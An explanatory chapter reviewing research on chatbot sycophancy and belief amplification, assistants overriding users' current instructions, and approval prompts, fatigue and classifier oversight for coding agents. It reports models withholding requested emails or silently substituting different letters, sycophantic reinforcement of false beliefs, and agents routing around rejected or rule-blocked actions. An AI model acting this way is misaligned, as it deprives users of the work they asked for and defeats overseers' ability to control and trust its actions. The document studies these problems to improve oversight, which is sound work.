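In a conversation with a chatbot, the loop can close within minutes, because each reply depends on what the user has already written. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that this can strengthen false and harmful beliefs. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They call their account bidirectional belief amplification, and it has four steps:

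1. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, which favours answers that agree with the user.
2. A user who voices a suspicion, for example that colleagues are plotting against them, receives a fluent and confident reply that supports it.
3. The user takes the reply as objective confirmation from a knowledgeable companion and holds the belief more firmly.
4. The user's next message expresses the stronger belief, and the chatbot adapts to it.

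Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for people who are isolated or who form confident beliefs on little evidence, as some people with psychosis do. Heavy use of a chatbot can reduce contact with friends and coworkers who might question such a belief.

To test the mechanism, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a set degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six characters, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. More paranoia on either side led to more on the other. This shows that the model adapts to a paranoid conversation partner, but not that a person would do the same, since no person took part. Two members of the team report seeing similar dynamics in patients at British mental health clinics, but cause and effect are hard to establish from such cases.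 The team describes many aspects of its proposal as speculative and says that nobody knows how common belief amplification is.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) replace the simulated patient with a mathematical model of a user. She starts at even odds between a true statement and a false one. In each round she voices one of the two, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a three-in-five chance of favouring the truth. An impartial reply reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports what she just said, whether or not that claim is true. She then updates her belief before the next round.

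Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent confident of a false statement. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made random claims unrelated to the user's opinion misled the user significantly less often than the sycophantic one, so some of the harm came from the feedback itself and not just from false information.

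Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. A chatbot restricted to true statements still misled some users by selecting facts that fit their beliefs. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic did much better, but they still reached false conclusions more often with a moderately sycophantic chatbot than with an impartial one. When most replies were sycophantic, these users noticed the pattern and discounted the replies. They found selective use of facts harder to detect than fabrication, and a sycophantic chatbot limited to true statements misled them more often than one that could make things up.

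The "ideal" user in the paper's title calculates perfectly, but the uninformed version of that user is wrong about how the chatbot chooses its replies. For the informed user, Bayesian updating limits the damage. Someone who starts at even odds and understands how the replies arise can reach 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy that she considers possible. So in the model a warning provides most of the protection, but real users may benefit less. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two men whose delusional conversations with chatbots were reported by the *New York Times*. Both came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but carried on.

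*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) uses mathematics from physics to model the same spiral as a system that can settle in either of two states. Like the small model, this one has a critical threshold, beyond which sycophantic feedback systematically strengthens the user's initial view.

### When an assistant holds users to their past

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) uses the term relational schema lock-in for cases where an assistant's understanding of a user, built up over earlier exchanges, overrides the user's current instruction without the user's authorisation. This is the opposite of sycophancy, in which a chatbot gives too much weight to what the user says now. Relational schema lock-in belongs with loop lock-in because the loop keeps going in a direction the person is trying to leave.

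Yang first gathered 118 public reports of AI systems handling users' histories and intentions. In one, a user asked for a last image prompt. The assistant refused, pointed out that the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day, and called the requests procrastination. A programmer's similar report doesn't qualify, because he had told the assistant at the start of a project not to give him complete code so that he could learn. He was pleased when it later held him to this. Because people chose which cases to post, the reports can show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

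Yang then tested six language models. Each spent ten rounds discussing an executive's decision to remove a senior employee, and then received an instruction that contradicted the position reached in the discussion, such as to write an email offering the employee his job back. Five of the models also received the instructions without the discussion, and wrote all 130 documents requested. After the discussion, the six models wrote 197 of 270. GPT-5.5 wrote all 45 of its documents, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only 4. Of the 197 documents, 71 contained changes that nobody had requested, mostly apologies or conciliatory phrases.

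In a second scenario, a founder talked through a plan to take a company public, decided against it, and asked for an email telling the board. The model wrote that email in only 9 of 90 responses. In 36, it wrote an email announcing a pause or delay instead, and in the other 45 it withheld the email.

These tests show that the models act differently when the conversation history conflicts with the user's current request. Some of their objections may be reasonable, since the user reversed course without giving a reason and a human adviser might well ask for one. Yang notes that nobody has tested how the models behave when the user explains the change. Altering the email without telling the user is harder to defend, because the model raises no objection that the user could answer.

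Yang's last study measured how such interventions affect people. The 360 participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. After another investor withdrew $6,000, they chose to pull out completely and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang scripted six responses to this request and randomly assigned one to each participant.

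| Assistant's response | Sent any letter | Sent a letter that cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the participant's earlier reasons | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Reopened the decision without citing them | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Openly opposed going ahead, citing the shared history | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view | 60.7% | 60.7% |
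| Wrote a letter that suspended the investment, without pointing this out | 86.7% | 11.7% |

Open resistance reduced the number of letters sent, but every letter sent followed the participant's instruction. The other form of intervention, which Yang calls artifact substitution, left the number of letters almost unchanged but altered what they did. Three-quarters of the participants in that group sent the suspension letter. Of these 45 people, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. Participants rated the substituting assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the one that complied.

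Just asking permission to comment cut sending by more than a quarter, so even a polite, visible interruption has a drawback. But participants at least know they have a decision to make. Most people sent a substituted letter even though the full text was on the screen and they could request changes or hold it back. An approval step that shows only the finished letter leaves them to find the difference. Yang recommends that the system disclose any material departure separately from the document and require explicit approval for it.

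The study has three main limits. Since the assistant followed a script, the study measures how people react to each form of intervention but doesn't measure how often real assistants intervene. Reopening the decision had no detectably different effect when the assistant cited the participant's earlier reasons, so the effect may have come from the interruption itself. In the group whose assistant complied, 43 per cent also ended up preferring suspension, so the assistant can't account for every change of mind. Yang also asked for people's final intention only after the letter had gone, so it is unclear whether those who sent the suspension letter had missed the change or accepted it.

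### The lock-in hypothesis

Training may also connect the separate loops between individual people and machines. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from new data. They predict that this process will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that are hard to give up.

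The mathematical model has N − 1 people and one AI, all estimating the same unknown quantity. In each round, every person takes a new, noisy but unbiased measurement. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs into an estimate and sends it back, and each person combines that estimate with their own measurements. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier belief, so they count that belief twice. The AI then learns from these updated beliefs, and the double-counting continues.

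Let λ1 be the weight that the AI gives each person's belief and λ2 the weight that each person gives the AI's. Everyone's belief converges on the truth if (N − 1)λ1λ2 is at most 1, and nobody's does if it is above 1. With 100 people and one AI, weights just over 0.1 on both sides are enough to cross this threshold. A person's own measurements add the same amount of confidence every round, but the confidence that comes back through the AI compounds, so above the threshold, confidence from the early rounds outweighs all later evidence.

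This threshold plays the same role as wa = 1 in the small model. The person in the small model was biased from the start, whereas nobody in Qiu and colleagues' model is biased, and chance errors in the first measurements are enough to make everyone confident in a false belief.

The proof assumes that the people never learn that the AI is repeating them, and that all of the AI's knowledge comes from them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and independent sources of AI capability work against this reinforcement, and that people tend to give each member's view less weight as a group grows. The last point matters because the low threshold of 0.1 assumes 100 people. With one person and one AI, λ1λ2 itself has to exceed 1, so at least one side must give the other's belief more weight than its own.

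Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. These simulated people consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that drew its views from theirs. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Some convergence was to be expected, because the simulated people had no other source of information and followed instructions on how far to trust the authority.

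The researchers looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. If the hypothesis is right, the ideas in users' messages should become less varied, and the decline should speed up after each update to a model trained on newer human data. For concepts to do with morality, politics or religion, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. After each of the three updates they could examine, the trend in variety turned downwards on their main measure. When they followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

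The downward turns are the most interesting of these results, because gradual changes in who uses ChatGPT would not normally produce a break on a particular date. But they don't show why variety fell. An update can change what a model is good at, and people may then use it for a narrower set of tasks without changing their beliefs. Messages can also become less varied without people coming to share a false belief. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and want randomised experiments, which they think chatbot companies are best placed to run.

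## Pausing an AI agent to ask for approval

A loop between one developer and one agent is much easier to halt than one that runs through a whole population. Most coding agents already pause it with approval prompts, and toolkits such as LangGraph have this feature built in. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that pausing the agent is easy but deciding which actions to stop is hard. The person also has to consider each prompt before answering, and evidence from 2026 suggests that people often don't.

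### From proposed action to resumed run

Suppose the agent at the online shop has changed the rounding function and now proposes to recalculate the tax on every stored order. An approval prompt handles this in six steps.

1. The language model produces a tool call, here a shell command that runs a recalculation script. The program around the model holds the call instead of executing it.
2. A rule or a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) determines whether to ask. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order. Rules that always block come first, then rules that always allow, and anything that matches neither goes to a person. The designer sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage they could do.
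3. The run halts.
4. The screen displays the request, which may be the bare command or may include an explanation or the lines that would change.
5. The developer allows the action once, allows all actions of that kind from now on, or rejects it.
6. The run resumes. After an approval, the program executes the command and the agent carries on. After a rejection, the model receives the refusal and often looks for another way to finish the task.

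Steps 2, 4 and 6 each have a typical weakness. In step 2, the rules usually match the text of a command and not its effect, so a rule against the standard delete command doesn't stop an agent from deleting a file with a line of Python. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and traced 52 of them partly to this mismatch.

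The display in step 4 has a similar problem. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The developer at the shop would see the name of the recalculation script but not how many invoices it would alter. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian found that most approval prompts in commercial products show just a raw command on a single line. Previews of changed lines and summaries of plans give the user more information, but products tend to use them only for file edits and plans.

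An approval prompt could show more than the current request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study in which 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions. Its four displays range from a conventional prompt to one that links the current request to earlier actions and their combined consequences. The last display addresses the problem that an agent can do something forbidden through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

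A refusal can become ineffective at step 6. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. After one of them refused several requests from an agent, it stopped asking and tried another approach, and he couldn't tell whether that approach still did what he had refused. "Reject" can mean "don't run this command" or "don't do this at all", and most prompts don't let the user specify which.

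### Approving actions, batches and plans

A designer can ask for approval of each action, of a batch of finished changes, or of a plan before the work starts.

| Unit of approval | What the developer at the shop sees | What a refusal can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The command that runs the recalculation script | That one action | Many prompts, each with little context |
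| Batch | All the altered code and invoices, after the agent has finished | The changes becoming permanent | Large changes are hard to review, and some effects have already happened |
| Plan | "Round fractions of a cent up, then recalculate stored orders" | All of the work | The agent may depart from the plan |

Plan approval gives the developer the best chance of noticing that the whole approach is wrong, because the plan states the approach. But the plan can't show what the agent will run into along the way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 51 per cent of whom said they had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested. The agent therefore also needs to pause when it departs from the approved plan.

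Batch approval interrupts the user less often and lets them judge the actual effects of an agent's work. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, holds every change in a separate layer until the user accepts or discards the whole session. It also shows the agent what each command did. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the changes stayed in the separate layer, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions.

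The benefit in those 3 remaining tasks depends on someone reading the batch carefully, which may be difficult. More than half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. Reviewing a batch also can't prevent immediate effects, such as an agent reading a password and sending it elsewhere, so YoloFS still asks for approval before the agent opens sensitive files.

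### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

Approval fatigue means paying less attention to approval prompts because there are so many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents.

Neither rate measures attention, because most commands deserve approval and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a revision. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

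To measure directly how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a planted command that was clearly dangerous but never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent). Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

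The published counts also show that adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. They should have caught about 16 if their misses were independent of the classifier's.

There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at stake, so they may have read less closely than a developer whose own customer database was at risk. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what.

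Each tester also met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, and anyone's attention may fade with time, regardless of the number of prompts. A reviewer that blocks everything would catch every dangerous command, so the comparison also needs a false-alarm rate. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports one from a separate test, in which the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents.

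Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These users did have something at stake, but they had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

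The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is probably too wide for these limits to explain fully. The 13.6 per cent figure is much less reliable as an estimate of how often a developer at work would catch a dangerous command.

### What independent studies add

People did far better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

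| How the assistant got permission | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model passed some actions and sent the rest to the participant | 10 | 53.9% |
| The participant set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The prompts in Yan's study described each action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Both features made bad actions easier to spot than in Anthropic's study, where a single bad command appeared among many technical ones. The two studies also used different standards for what counted as a bad action. In Yan's study, most participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might welcome.

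The model in the second group sent all seven unrequested actions to the participant, so people in the first two groups made the final decision on them. Those who saw 10 prompts did no better than those who saw 18. Participants spent only about two minutes in total on their decisions, which is hardly enough to tire anyone, but the result still gives reason to doubt that fewer prompts automatically make people more careful.

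Rules set in advance may reduce fatigue by letting the user decide once, with a clear head, but a rule of "ask" seems less cautious than it sounds because it postpones the decision to a moment when the person may simply agree. Each participant in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the unrequested actions still led to prompts. They approved two-thirds of those, compared with 40 per cent in the first group and 46 per cent in the second. Yan can't explain the difference, because the prompts people saw depended on the rules they had chosen.

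Of the 107 developers who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 77 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Developers who review an agent's code closely may not review its actions as closely. Wu and colleagues found that, among developers who said they closely reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among other developers was 67 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading the finished code won't show whether the agent also copied a password file while working.

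Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 per cent, against 43 per cent of the others). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because they suspected that heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. These self-reports from volunteers show a correlation and don't establish its cause, but they suggest that warning developers about approval fatigue is unlikely to be enough.

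### Do more pauses make the loop safer?

The case for adding more prompts has an intuitive appeal, since a person can't stop an action that nobody shows them. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Some of the agent's actions would cause harm, and a pause comes before the harm is done.
2. If more actions trigger a pause, the person sees a larger share of the harmful ones.
3. The person can recognise a harmful action from what the prompt displays.
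4. When the person refuses, the harm doesn't happen.
5. The person's chance of recognising a harmful action doesn't fall as the number of pauses grows.

The conclusion is that more pauses prevent more harm.

Premise 1 holds for most prompts. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, although the gains shrink. If a designer already pauses the agent before deletions and payments, the next hundred prompts will cover actions much less likely to do damage. Premise 3 fails when the prompt shows a command but not its effect, and premise 4 fails when the agent reaches the same result by another route. These problems reduce the value of every prompt, but they don't make an additional prompt harmful.

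Pausing an agent so that the developer sees more of its harmful actions can prevent less harm only if the developer catches a smaller share of them. Suppose one policy pauses the agent rarely, and the developer sees half of all harmful actions and catches 17 per cent of those. That policy stops 8.5 per cent of harmful actions. A stricter policy pauses the agent before every action, so the developer sees all the harmful actions but catches only 5 per cent of them. The stricter policy therefore prevents less harm.

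The argument therefore holds if the reviewer's detection rate doesn't fall with load. It also holds if detection declines slightly, as long as the share of harmful actions the reviewer sees rises faster than detection falls. Anthropic's figures are the most direct evidence that detection falls substantially, but they can't establish that the prompts cause the decline.

### Turan's simulation

Turan modelled this trade-off using 125 actions that a coding agent might take, weighted towards difficult cases. Turan hand-labelled 42 of them as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules and a language model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated human reviewer.

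The reviewer's reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of actions already sent for review:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches everything up to their capacity, C. Each review beyond C lowers their reliability by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20 per cent after 40 more reviews and stays there.

A dangerous action (one labelled as needing approval or blocking) can get through in two ways. It can score below the threshold and run without review, or it can reach a reviewer who is too tired to catch it. Raising the escalation rate (the share of actions sent to the reviewer) means fewer dangerous actions skip review, but it also tires the reviewer, who then misses more of them. The safest rate is therefore somewhere between escalating nothing and escalating everything.

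| Capacity C | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises and then falls as the escalation rate increases. Turan first calculated the best policy without fatigue, counting a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and found that the agent should send almost everything to the reviewer. Adding fatigue moves the best policy away from full escalation.

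Turan chose the shape, slope and floor of the fatigue curve without measured data, and says the inverted U follows directly from that curve and isn't a finding about real people. In the same simulation, escalating everything would be safest if the reviewer never tired. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which is generous given that Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent early on. The labels are another weak point because one person assigned them, and three language-model "reviewers" with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about the same actions.

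If the curve is roughly right, the simulation can show which quantities matter. Switching from full escalation to the best escalation rate prevents another 13 to 17 per cent of the dangerous actions. Raising the reviewer's capacity from 10 to 50 prevents another 30 per cent or more under either policy. If real reviewers are anything like the simulated one, a clearer display or a second reviewer could help more than a well-tuned threshold.

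### When a pause is worth its cost

The same considerations give a rule for a single prompt. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, d the chance that the person catches it, L the loss that catching it would avert, and c the cost of the pause in time and broken concentration. The pause is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

In an invented example, one action in 1,000 is harmful (p = 0.001), the harm would cost $10,000, and each pause costs 50 cents of the developer's time. With Anthropic's early detection rate, d = 0.17, the expected gain from a pause is 0.001 × 0.17 × $10,000 = $1.70, more than three times the cost. At d = 0.05, the rate after 50 or more prompts, the gain falls to $0.50. This only equals the cost, so the pause is no longer worthwhile, even though the action is as dangerous as before.

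This calculation still flatters the prompt, because it treats each one as separate. If prompts cause fatigue, every prompt also makes the later ones less effective. Call this extra cost f:

p × d × L > c + f

f is the sum, over all later prompts, of the drop in detection times p × L. Anthropic's two detection rates differ by 12 percentage points over roughly 50 prompts, which would be 0.24 points per prompt if the decline were steady. One prompt then reduces the expected gain from each later prompt by 0.001 × 0.0024 × $10,000, or 2.4 cents. If 40 more prompts are still to come, f is 96 cents and the true cost of the first prompt is $1.46, which leaves it barely worthwhile.

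The extra cost is much larger when something important comes later in the session. Suppose that one of the 40 prompts is for approving a change to the live payment system, with a 1 per cent chance of a $100,000 loss. Each earlier prompt reduces the value of that approval prompt by $2.40. Ten needless questions about code formatting would therefore cost $5 in time and another $24 in weaker protection for the payment system.

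The size of f is the least certain part of this rule. If attention fades with time alone, f is zero, and the remedy is a rest or a change of reviewer. An experimenter could separate the effects of time and prompts by giving people sessions of equal length with different numbers of prompts, and putting the dangerous command at the same minute in each.

### Where to put the pauses

In the rule, L is the loss that a refusal averts, or the difference between catching a mistake now and catching it later. This difference is small when the developer can easily undo the change. If reversing a bad edit takes $20 of work, a prompt saves about 3 cents on average, even with a 1 per cent chance of error and a detection rate of 17 per cent. Pauses belong before steps that nobody can reverse. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks with known outcomes that Zhong and colleagues studied, 40 per cent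 caused partly or wholly permanent damage.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that applies such a policy by default. Its agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. They need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory or to submit a workflow (a job for the computing system to run). The developers added the home directory rule after trying out the system, because an unreviewed edit there could change the agent's own permissions.

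The timing of a check matters as well as the reversibility of an action, because an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. If an agent goes wrong in the second of ten steps, a user who checks after the third loses one further step of work, while a user who checks only at the end loses eight. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou and colleagues treated the timing of confirmations as a scheduling problem and placed checkpoints within a task. Salerno and colleagues report that the study's 48 participants, who each worked through seven short trials, preferred intermediate confirmation to a single check at the end. This preference doesn't prove that people caught more errors, and six of the seven trials contained an error, which made checking more rewarding than it usually is.

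The end of a subtask is a good time for such a check because the person has a complete piece of work to judge and because, as the studies of proactive assistants found, people tolerate interruptions better between units of work. The two placement rules conflict when an irreversible step falls in the middle of a subtask, and the pause then has to come before that step. Designers can sometimes avoid the conflict by having the agent prepare irreversible steps but not carry them out until the subtask is finished. At the shop, the agent could calculate the new tax for every order, write the results to a separate file, and ask once before replacing any invoice.

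Developers' preferences are broadly similar. When Wu and colleagues asked them when an agent should check in, 65 per cent chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent chose ambiguous instructions. The reason to pause over an ambiguous instruction is missing information, so it applies even when the action is safe. In the checkout example, the agent would have paused before the first edit to ask whether to calculate tax on each item or on the whole order. This kind of pause is harder to build, because the agent has to detect that the instruction is ambiguous.

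### If a machine does the approving

Auto mode takes most of these decisions away from the user. According to Anthropic, read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. A classifier reviews the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries something else. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system asks the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

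One objection to automated review is that it removes the human from the decision. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and automated reviewers that offered little transparency or control. Approval prompts also let users give consent as well as spot danger, and a classifier can only infer consent from what the user has already written.

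Anthropic's results support this part of the objection. In a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a set of proposed changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, a mistake the user would not have made. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the 11 per cent of dangerous commands that auto mode missed in the August study would still have gone through.

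But someone who clicks "allow" without reading isn't deciding much either. If users pay as little attention as Anthropic's testers suggest, the prompts preserve the appearance of human control while leaving the user responsible for the result. Automated review can also free attention for decisions where the user has information that the classifier lacks. Wu and colleagues cite usage data consistent with this, in which experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

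The objection is strongest when the stakes are high and the reviewer is careful. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For routine work, the evidence favours the classifier, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the classifier.

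An automated check is a break point, in the sense used here, only when it lets the user see the evidence and make a choice. If it blocks an action and the agent simply tries something else, no person is involved. The difference matters for errors that the user and the agent share, because an automated check can miss them. A classifier that compares the agent's action with the developer's request might well let the agent recalculate the shop's invoices, because the developer asked for the same fix there and the request already contains the mistake about rounding.

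## Making people form their own judgement first

The developer might notice a shared mistake that a classifier lets through, but only by thinking about the tax problem independently of the agent's account of it. Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes a person think before seeing or accepting a machine's answer. It differs from an approval prompt, which the developer can answer without thinking.

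The idea comes from medicine, where many wrong diagnoses result from biased reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge. Clinicians have used checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requirements to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the approach to AI advice. They cite studies indicating that taking such steps while making a decision improves diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias in advance.

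### What the user has to do

Cognitive forcing can take several forms. At the online shop, they might work like this:

- Answering first: the developer reads the failing test and types in the tax the order should carry, with a reason. The screen then displays the agent's diagnosis, and the developer can keep or change the answer.
- Waiting: the diagnosis appears after a delay. The designer hopes that the developer will form a guess in the meantime, but the developer may read e-mail instead.
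- Requesting the advice: the diagnosis stays hidden until the developer clicks a button, which they can do immediately.
- Stating what would change one's mind: before accepting the diagnosis, the developer writes down what would show it to be wrong, such as a rule that tax is rounded once per order.

Having developers answer first records what they thought without the machine, whereas after a delay or a button press, nobody can tell whether they thought about the problem. Stating what would change their minds comes after the machine's answer, so it can't stop that answer from influencing them, but it gives them something specific to look for.

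### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues analysed data from 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient in each with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four.

Some participants worked without the AI, and some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others got the same explanations in one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds with a message on screen that the AI was processing the image, or clicked a button to see the suggestion. The results for choosing which ingredient to remove were as follows.

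| | Correct, all questions | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong), but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also barely changed the overall score. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and forcing raised accuracy on those by 19 points. The averages imply that on the rest, accuracy fell from about 72 per cent with immediate advice to 67 per cent with forcing, which nearly cancelled the gain. Forcing is therefore most useful when the AI is often wrong, or when following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

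The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting. Forcing also had less effect on the complete decision, which included the replacement ingredient. Overreliance on that decision fell from 30 to 26 per cent, which could be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Participants who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less and be less willing to use it. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex. But average trust and willingness to use the system were only slightly lower with forcing, and neither difference was statistically significant. Sceptical people may both give lower ratings and check more carefully, which would produce the same correlation even if nobody disliked forcing.

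The benefits were also uneven. The researchers divided participants by their "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2 to 11 per cent among people with a high need for cognition, but only from 3 to 6 per cent among the others. Both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient to remove (from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent), so the gap appeared only when they also had to find the best replacement. The people with a high need for cognition were also the ones who liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate advice.

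### Why an independent answer helps

People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues list this effect, which psychologists call anchoring, among the obstacles to overseeing agents. A reviewer who starts from the system's answer and then agrees with it adds little evidence that the answer is right.

Suppose an accountant gets 70 per cent of yes-or-no tax questions right, a machine gets 80 per cent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the accountant answers before seeing the machine's answer, then out of 100 questions they will both be right on 56, both be wrong on 6, and disagree on 38. If the accountant sees the machine's answer first and adopts it without checking half the time, they will both be wrong on 13. When both are wrong, their answers match and nobody has a reason to check them, so having the accountant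 answer first cuts the number of these unchecked mistakes from 13 to 6.

The accountant still has to settle the 38 disagreements. The machine is right in 24 of them, so always deferring to it gives 80 correct answers in 100, the same as the machine alone. The accountant improves on the machine only by settling more than 24 of the 38 correctly. Forcing can reveal a disagreement but gives the person no new way to resolve it, which may be why it did little for the overall score in the experiment on meals.

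The benefit also depends on when the person answers. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered before seeing the network's answer each time, but they still absorbed its bias because they had seen its earlier answers. At the shop, a developer who has already read the agent's report of a "rounding bug" will probably have rounding in mind when asked for an independent diagnosis, so the question has to come before the agent's first report.

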